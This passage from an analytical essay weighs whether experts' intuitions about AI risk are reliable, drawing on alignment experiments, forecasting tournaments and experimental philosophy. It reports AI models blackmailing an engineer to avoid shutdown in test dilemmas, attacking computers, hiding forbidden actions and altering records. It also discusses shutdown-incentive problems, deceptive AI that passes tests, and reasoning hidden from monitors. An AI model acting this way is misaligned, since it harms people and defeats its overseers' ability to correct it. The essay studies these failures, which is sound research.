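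This feedback is quick, but it consists of other people's judgments. If Soares is wrong about the hard bit, a researcher who drops a plan on his advice learns a false lesson. A philosopher's blog post about the book *Forming Impressions* (2020) defends this kind of learning. The author thinks philosophers can improve one another's intuitions by drawing distinctions, clarifying meanings and proposing analogies. A commenter objected that people can make the same material coherent in many ways, and that nothing in the process identifies the true one. The author replied that methods such as drawing distinctions are known to help in general. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much they help with a question on which nobody has seen an outcome.

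*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that hard-to-check alignment research will contain undetected systematic errors, whether humans or AI systems do it. It also points out that human researchers share biases. Five colleagues who approve an argument because they were all taught the same assumption give much less assurance than five who examined it independently.

Mathematics gives stricter feedback, and MIRI researchers got some when they tried to describe an agent that would let people switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task, and its designers add a shutdown button and offer 4 points for shutting down when it is pressed. The agent does better by keeping people away from the button. If the designers raise the offer to 15, it does better by getting someone to press it. If they offer exactly what the agent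 would have expected from carrying on, it has no preference either way, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new AI it creates. If mending a loose wire would lose it any points, it will leave the wire loose. MIRI researchers and their co-authors described difficulties like these in 2015 and left the problem open. Yudkowsky later wrote that they had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for such an agent.

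Anyone can check a counterexample like the loose wire, and a formula fails as soon as someone finds one. People who did this work for years may well have become very good at seeing how an incentive scheme will go wrong. However, they practised on idealised agents that maximise a fixed quantity, and companies do not write down such a quantity for the networks they train. As with Yudkowsky's homework on expected utility, the practice doesn't show whether real systems behave like those agents.

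### Fifty refuted plans

Suppose a veteran has correctly refuted fifty alignment plans. How strongly this suggests that the problem is close to hopeless depends on how often plans would work if the problem were solvable.

Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% probability that no plan people could devise would work. If one plan in twenty would work in a world where alignment is soluble, fifty independent failures in a row would have only about an 8% chance in that world, and the outsider should raise the probability to about 93%. If only one plan in two hundred would work, the same run of failures would have a 78% chance, and the outsider should raise it to just 56%. Refuting bad plans teaches the veteran a great deal about them but nothing about which of these rates is right.

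The plans are probably not independent either, since many come from people who read the same essays. If every plan so far was bad, a perfect record of rejection is weak evidence of the critic's skill, because someone who rejected plans without reading them would have the same record. To test whether a critic can recognise a good plan, someone would have to include a few good ones among the plans the critic reviews, but no one has a plan for superintelligence that both camps accept as good.

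Yudkowsky uses an example from the history of neural networks to argue that people will not find alignment's simple, robust ideas in time. For decades, most networks used a component called a sigmoid, which passed training signals through many layers very badly. The ReLU, a much simpler component that outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, works far better, but researchers took decades to find and popularise it. The example also shows how someone could have accurately catalogued the failures of deep networks for years and still wrongly concluded that no one could train one.

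A long run of refutations means more if every plan fails for the same reason. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post about what makes the problem technically hard, says that all approaches share a stumbling block. If so, a critic can reject new plans the way a physicist rejects a new perpetual motion machine. But then the refutations are only as strong as the one argument they all rest on. The post also says that many people think most safety work misses the hard part, but that they agree less on what the hard part is. This counts against the idea that years of practice have taught them all to see the same thing.

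### Experiments as a source of correction

Alignment researchers can now get feedback from the behaviour of actual models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant more often explained its ethical reasons for making the right choice, and the best set of these brought the rate down to about 3%. In another dataset, the assistant advised a person facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself. Three million tokens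 (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

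Several of these results showed the researchers that they had guessed wrong, which is a good sign in a learning environment. They also recorded a clear case of wicked feedback, in which training on examples similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A team that had looked only at the test would have become more confident in a method that had done little to fix the underlying problem.

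Where feedback is this fast, experience may matter less than the number of attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults measurable by public benchmarks, such as deception and flattery of users. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score. Claude averaged 85%, and made more than 150 attempts in one run.

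The people had far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, and the comparison did not include novices, so it cannot show that experience is worthless. It does count against the idea that veterans of safety research can judge what will work well enough to replace trial and error. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults with objective benchmarks, and veterans who claim tacit knowledge usually claim it about problems without such benchmarks.

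Researchers have been moving towards work with better feedback. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, once aimed to explain fully how a model works. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is the need to understand why Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

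Jack Lindsey's report also qualifies his colleagues' good news, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had already described new failures, found after the progress on blackmail, in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

The feedback may be getting worse. Researchers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If this continues, researchers will find it harder to tell why a model behaved well, just as knowing why becomes more important.

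### Whether the lessons carry over

Experience with today's models helps in judging a superintelligence only if the same regularities hold for both, and specialists with access to the same results disagree about whether they do. Evan Hubinger, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about future ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic explains that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees in the same article that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem, and that nobody has yet seen how well today's methods will work on it.

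One reason for this caution is that an AI could be deceptive. If it wanted to act against its developers but could tell that it would fail, it would have a reason to behave well until its chances improved. It would then pass the same tests as an AI that meant no harm. Passing those tests should therefore reassure people only to the extent that a dangerous AI would have been likely to fail them.

A reader who replied to Hubinger disagreed that present systems do not yet involve the hard part. The reader argued that people have now built quite general AI and found that intelligence "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". In the reader's account, a model absorbs a mostly benign character from human writing, and later training would have to push very hard to turn it into something else. This is real evidence against the view that every capable system will pursue a goal ruthlessly, but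 weaker evidence against the view that trouble starts only above human ability.

Testing on larger models is a partial check. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had practised on. Kutasov and colleagues applied their techniques to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Such results can show that a regularity has held so far. Besides any difference in size, a superintelligence could also defeat the people checking it, and no experiment on a weaker system reproduces that.

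### Engineers and the systems they know

The same two conditions apply to machine learning engineers who see little danger, and their work meets both for a wide range of questions. Engineers find out within hours or weeks whether a network learns and whether a fix holds up on fresh data. Pope's claim that alignment techniques usually survive a change of training method concerns something engineers have had many chances to observe.

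Until very recently, though, every system in that experience was too weak to do much harm. Suppose an engineer has watched 1,000 training runs without a catastrophe. If the next run is of the same kind, she can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.3% per run. That figure doesn't apply if the next run produces a system far more capable than any before it. Her experience of fixing faults is limited in the same way, because it comes from systems she could always switch off and retrain.

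Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters fighting a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the steel frame is unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters have excellent intuitions about ordinary fires, but this building doesn't behave like the ones they learned from. The attacks Lindsey describes have begun to give engineers experience with systems that do real damage, but people can still stop these systems.

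The best experts Klein studied were fairly good at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Weather forecasters know that someone in another region understands the local conditions better, and a structural engineer will send a question about chemistry to a chemical engineer. An outsider can look for the same habit in the AI risk debate. An engineer shows it when she says that current models respond well to correction but that she doesn't know what a superintelligence would do. An engineer who says that nothing could go seriously wrong has gone beyond her experience, and so has a conceptual researcher who moves from the faults in a shutdown formula to near certainty that everyone will die.

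### The feeling of having understood

People cannot make up for missing feedback by consulting their own confidence. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but his sense of insight into the next candidate was as strong as before. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Weak but repetitive evidence can therefore make people very confident. Someone who has read a hundred essays built on the same few premises has a lot of consistent information, and may feel confident for that reason.

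A sudden feeling of insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 300 participants and a plan registered in advance. Participants unscrambled one word in a statement, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (quoted in Indiana Public Media, 2023), and then rated how true the statement was. Solving the puzzle gave them no information about whether the statement was true, yet they rated statements as truer when they had solved the scrambled word, even if the statements were false. The effect was larger when they reported an "aha" moment, at about 0.63 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized.

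Two years later, Laukkonen's group tried the same method with broader beliefs, such as the idea that people's core qualities are fixed. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022) reports that 3,000 participants, including those in a direct replication, rated such beliefs as truer when they solved the puzzle and felt an "aha". A further experiment with 1,564 people found this effect only when the feeling came at the same time as the belief.

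These studies measured ratings given within moments of a puzzle, so they don't show that felt insight can sustain a belief for twenty years. The effect also requires the insight and the claim to coincide, which limits what it could explain, but a persuasive essay can easily supply both at once. A reader may suddenly see why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, which is a genuine insight, and in the same paragraph read that everyone will die. Another may finally understand how a network adjusts its weights while reading that such a system could never threaten anyone. Laukkonen and colleagues note that feelings of insight usually do accompany correct ideas, so they shouldn't be ignored, but neither reader can tell from the feeling alone which of the two claims warrants it.

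*The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, examines what people do after such a feeling. Nobody has time to examine every question fully, so people need some signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen argues that they often use a sense of clarity. This usually works, because real understanding does make things clearer. But a system of ideas can give people a sense of clarity without understanding, for example by offering a ready explanation for everything, and then they stop inquiring too soon. His examples include conspiracy theories and the simple numerical scores that institutions use to make complicated matters look settled.

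A veteran who can sort any new alignment proposal or warning about AI within a minute may be recognising patterns as a chess master does, or he may be applying a scheme that sorts everything. Both would feel like clarity to him. Nguyen compares the problem to food that manufacturers have designed to be irresistible. People have learned to be a little wary of snacks that taste too good, and he suggests being equally wary of ideas that make everything seem clear too easily.

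## How specialists and generalists compare as forecasters

An outsider trying to tell who has understood the AI problem can compare people's predictions with what happened, rather than rely on a sense of clarity. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes experiments by Önkal and colleagues in which participants gave more weight to advice from a forecaster with a good record, but no extra weight to high status alone. Few AI veterans have published enough dated probabilities to build such a record, but researchers have compared specialists as a group with well-informed generalists, first on politics and more recently on AI.

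### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

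The score splits into parts that correspond to different virtues. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that all the 70% forecasts sit together, and then:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of events and how often those events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and how often all events happened. It is large when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a fraction *f* of all events happen, it equals *f*(1 − *f*).

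Suppose Anna and Ben have the same knowledge and forecast the same 100 events. Both sort the events into the same two groups of 50, one likelier to happen than the other. In the likelier group, 35 events (70%) happen, and in the other group, 15 (30%) do. Anna gives each event in the likelier group a 70% chance and each event in the other group a 30% chance. Ben gives them 95% and 5%.

| | Anna | Ben | Someone who always says 50% |
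|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.25 |

Ben knows far more than the person who always says 50%, yet he gets a worse score. An outsider who knew his track record could still learn as much from him as from Anna by reading his 95% as 70%. A veteran who had both gained insight and become entrenched might look like Ben, judging well which dangers are more serious but giving inflated probabilities for all of them. But people can only correct for the inflation if the veteran has answered many questions whose outcomes they know.

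### Experts against newspaper readers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Nearly all had postgraduate training, and they averaged about twelve years of experience. He asked them, for example, whether a governing party would stay in power or whether a country's economy would grow faster. The forecasts covered periods from a year or two to a decade. Most questions had three possible outcomes, which were roughly no change, more of something and less of it.

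Secondary accounts differ on how many forecasts he collected. Some give about 28,000, or more exactly 27,450, and others give 82,361. The larger figure is almost exactly three times the smaller, and experts had to give a probability for each of three outcomes, so the smaller figure probably counts questions answered and the larger counts probabilities.

Tetlock's experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. A specialist on the Soviet Union might also forecast Canadian politics, which she knew roughly as well as an attentive newspaper reader. Tetlock found that specialists did hardly better, if at all, than experts forecasting outside their fields. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings did considerably worse than both groups. Some knowledge clearly helped, but the benefit levelled off long before a decade of study.

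He also compared the experts with simple rules. One rule gave every outcome the same probability, and the experts struggled to beat it. Another assumed that recent trends would continue. It did better than the experts, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. Experts whom journalists often consulted tended to be more overconfident than lesser-known experts.

This is evidence against any claim that years of study alone improve forecasts, but we can infer little from it about engineers, who get much faster feedback than political experts do.

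### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some of Tetlock's experts did much better than others. Their profession, politics and years of experience explained little of the difference, but their style of thinking, which he measured with a questionnaire, explained more. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's image of the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Tetlock's hedgehogs tried to explain events with a single favourite theory and were confident in the result. His foxes drew on several theories, noticed where they conflicted and were more willing to admit doubt.

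Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own field than outside it, particularly on long-range questions, while foxes gained a little from their expertise. Tetlock's explanation was that hedgehogs know more facts they can use to support their theories in their own field, so they make more extreme forecasts there. For someone who thinks like a hedgehog, immersion would produce the entrenchment that critics of AI veterans describe.

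Tetlock also measured how experts reacted to surprises. He asked them beforehand how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various events were if that view was correct and if a rival view was. From these answers he could calculate how much each expert should revise their confidence once the outcome was known.

Suppose a specialist is 80% confident that a regime is stable, and she puts the chance of a coup within five years at 10% if she is right and 50% if her rivals are right. A coup then happens. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, which would lower her confidence from 80% to about 44%. When events went against them, Tetlock's foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and his hedgehogs about 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up 59% confident and a typical hedgehog 73% confident. Both moved too little by their own earlier estimates, so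 the shortfall doesn't depend on Tetlock's opinion of what the coup meant.

When their forecasts failed, the experts gave reasons for not changing their minds. They said that the predicted event had nearly happened, that it was still coming, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Any of these explanations can be true. A pessimist about AI can likewise say that the catastrophe is merely late, and an optimist can say, after AI passes a test he thought it would fail, that the test never measured real reasoning. Tetlock's method makes such excuses harder to use because it defines the event before anyone knows the outcome.

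Hedgehogs have a defence that matters for AI. People who issue bold warnings will sometimes foresee a great upheaval that cautious forecasters miss, and they may think that makes many false alarms worth accepting. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to forgive errors of this kind, the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The defence supports warning people about a danger better than it supports calling that danger 99% likely.

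Yudkowsky, who derives much of his outlook from expected utility theory, sounds like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs. So does anyone who is sure, based on one principle, that neural networks can never be dangerous. But Tetlock's results are averages, so a particular hedgehog's central idea may still be correct.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified generalists who forecast unusually well year after year, and called them superforecasters. A superforecaster doesn't need to know much about a subject before forecasting on it. Most of the tournament questions closed within a year or two.

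*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, compared superforecasters with specialists on threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They worked alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The median specialist estimated a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 1%.

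The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar and the institute report a median estimate of 3% for extinction through AI by 2100 among 29 AI specialists, against 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the specialists and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Some of the gap may reflect who chose to take part. The AI specialists had volunteered, and 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of superforecasters.

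People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Special knowledge of AI wouldn't obviously raise someone's estimates for the other two, so a general sense of how fragile the world is probably influences all three, though that sense could be accurate.

Almost nobody changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, where any errors would soon be apparent.

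That pattern fits entrenchment and sincere pessimism equally well. Someone who thinks the danger starts when AI surpasses people should expect fairly ordinary years until then and disaster afterwards. Karger and colleagues also report that the most worried participants overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk, which is harder to explain by sincere pessimism. McCluskey (2023), a superforecaster who took part, admits to something similar in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He writes that after so much time on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, so he had not prepared a reply to them.

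The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Within both groups, those who did this well gave lower estimates of the danger. The five AI specialists in the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction through AI, close to the superforecasters' figure. This would support the sceptics if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting events. But superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting one another, and as Hadshar and the institute note, they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

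### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, whom they found largely through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

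In the study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The two groups still did not overlap, since the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%.

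Estimates moved little, and arguments did not clearly cause the movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like a point from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

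| Median estimate | Specialists or concerned group | Superforecasters or sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 (2023 follow-up, at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 (2023 follow-up) | 32% | 1% |
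| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years (2023 follow-up) | 40% | 30% |

The bottom row shows an agreement that does not appear in the headline figures. It covers outcomes including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. Many sceptics thought that machines would still need people for a long tail of tasks, and that AI would gain control of the physical world much more slowly than it gained cognitive skill.

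Much of the remaining disagreement was about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. In an invented example, if disaster requires five steps that each have a 25% chance, the total risk is about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five safeguards that are each 95% likely to hold, the risk is about 23%. These totals are close to the two groups' initial estimates, yet neither depends on an extreme opinion about any single step.

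The arithmetic works only if people take the earlier steps into account when estimating each figure, which they find hard to do. An AI clever enough to escape control may also be able to get past the next safeguard, so a sceptic who treats the steps as independent will underestimate the risk. The concerned group's safeguards can also depend on one another, since the other four aren't needed if a government shuts down a project early.

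Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluation organisation such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from opposite groups. Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so a sceptic can't consistently expect to become much more worried soon.

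Both groups were willing to learn from experts, but they disagreed about who the experts were. Another question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would halve their estimates of the danger. This would have reassured the concerned group a great deal, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters changed their minds, which mattered less to the concerned group.

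Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion that a lack of engagement does not explain the disagreement. "Moderate" is the better word because eighty hours, though a serious effort for an outsider, is only two weeks of full-time work. A veteran who says that understanding took ten years can object that this is too little.

### AI questions that have since resolved

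The tournament's short-range questions are a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 that had resolved. Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks, and AI did far better on those benchmarks than either group had expected.

| AI result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
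|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, specialists had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The median specialist had expected the mathematics medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

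The four results are not independent, since all of them depended on language models improving faster than people had expected. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress, but this would overstate the evidence. It is safer to treat the results as little more than a single one, worth perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. That still favours the specialists, and it supports the complaint that generalists rely too much on how slowly the world usually changes.

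The climate questions weaken the evidence that specialists forecast AI better because they know more about it. Specialists had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to be capturing nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and the true amount was a small fraction of either forecast. Perhaps specialists in general expect their technology to advance quickly, and those in AI looked better only because AI did advance quickly. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether that tendency or real knowledge of AI explains their results.

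Specialists and generalists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same in politics. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Assuming little change worked well for most of these questions but badly for those about AI.

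The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. This may mean that skill at short-range forecasting does not help with the long-range question. It may also mean that the questions could not separate the camps, since the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the near future and so would get similar scores whichever group is right about 2100.

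Since then the generalists have moved towards the specialists' views on how fast AI will advance, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the specialists' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

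These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. In the specialists' forecasts, the conditional chance reaches 62.5% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Nine months earlier the institute had asked the same panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average estimate by 0.39 of a point and specialists by 0.20, and the two groups ended up close together. Events seem to have changed opinions more than the four months of argument in 2022, which moved hardly anyone. The sceptics in the follow-up had predicted this when they asked for demonstrations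 instead of theory. But the people and the question were different from those in 2022, and someone can accept that AI will matter as much as electricity did without thinking that it will kill everyone.

Both groups may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In the same survey, they forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Specialists forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

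### From short forecasts to extinction

Superforecasters may have the better general record, but it comes mostly from political and economic questions, so it gives an outsider limited reason to adopt something like their 0.38%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the average question in one large project was open for 214 days, and that there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over many decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because accuracy feedback is slow and nobody has found good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome.

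There is no default reason to favor specialists, since nobody has scored them on such questions either. They did better at forecasting AI benchmarks, but those forecasts concern how capable AI will be, and much of the dispute is about what capable AI will do. The tournament included a partial check on how much expectations about capability affect estimates of risk. Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters who answered a later survey had put extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised this to 1%, while the specialists went from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' slow timelines therefore explain part of their low estimates, but correcting those timelines would leave most of the disagreement in place.

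The gap between 20% and 0.12% also exaggerates how far specialists and generalists differ, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and concerned participants whom they expected to give a catastrophe more than 10%. In the tournament, which had a much wider group of participants, specialists and generalists differed by a factor of about eight on extinction, compared with about 170 between the medians in the follow-up. Some forecasters with good records are not sceptics. Commenters on the institute's announcement and on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose estimates of AI risk are higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters. One commenter guessed that its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

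Estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable, so a sceptic's 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely". When the institute's researchers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less affected, but nobody in the tournament tested this.

Averaging the two estimates does not help much, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives about 1.7%.

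More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, that would be further evidence that the specialists understood the pace of AI better, though it would not show that they understood the danger.

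It might still be unclear in 2100 who judged the risk correctly. Suppose an outsider thinks the true risk of a catastrophe by then is equally likely to be 20% or the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. If no catastrophe happens, the outsider should favour the sceptics' figure by only about 56% to 44%, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 80% under the first figure and 99.88% under the second.

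## Whether training in philosophy makes intuitions more reliable

Forecasting records cannot yet settle the long-range dispute about AI, and much conceptual alignment work produces judgments about imagined situations rather than forecasts. For example, alignment researchers judge what a very capable machine would do if someone tried to switch it off. Philosophers also judge imagined situations, with little feedback except one another's objections. Studies have tested whether philosophical training makes such judgments more reliable, and the results give some idea of whether long experience in alignment work is likely to do the same.

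### The challenge from experiments

Philosophers call this way of working the method of cases. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used it against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In his example, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, so the theory implies that he knows it. Most philosophers agree with Gettier that Smith doesn't know it, and they reject the theory.

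In the early 2000s some philosophers began asking members of the public to judge such cases. Horvath (2022) reviews the results in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*. Verdicts often shifted with factors irrelevant to their truth, such as the wording of a case or which case people had read just before. If someone calls the same action wrong after one story and acceptable after another, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken, and consulting the same intuition again won't show which. Some of the early findings look weaker now. The first study reported that verdicts on Gettier's cases depended on cultural background, but later research found that clear majorities agreed with Gettier across cultures and languages.

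### The expertise defence

Nearly all the early participants were lay people, most of them American undergraduates. Many philosophers replied that the experimenters had studied the wrong people. Their reply, known as the expertise defence, runs as follows:

1. Training in philosophy makes people better at judging imagined cases.
2. This improvement protects them from the distortions that affect lay people.
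3. Philosophical theories rest on the verdicts of trained philosophers.
4. So distortions in lay people's verdicts are no reason to distrust those theories.

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, point out that the first two claims are independent. A philosopher might handle difficult cases better than most people and still be just as easily swayed by the order in which she reads them.

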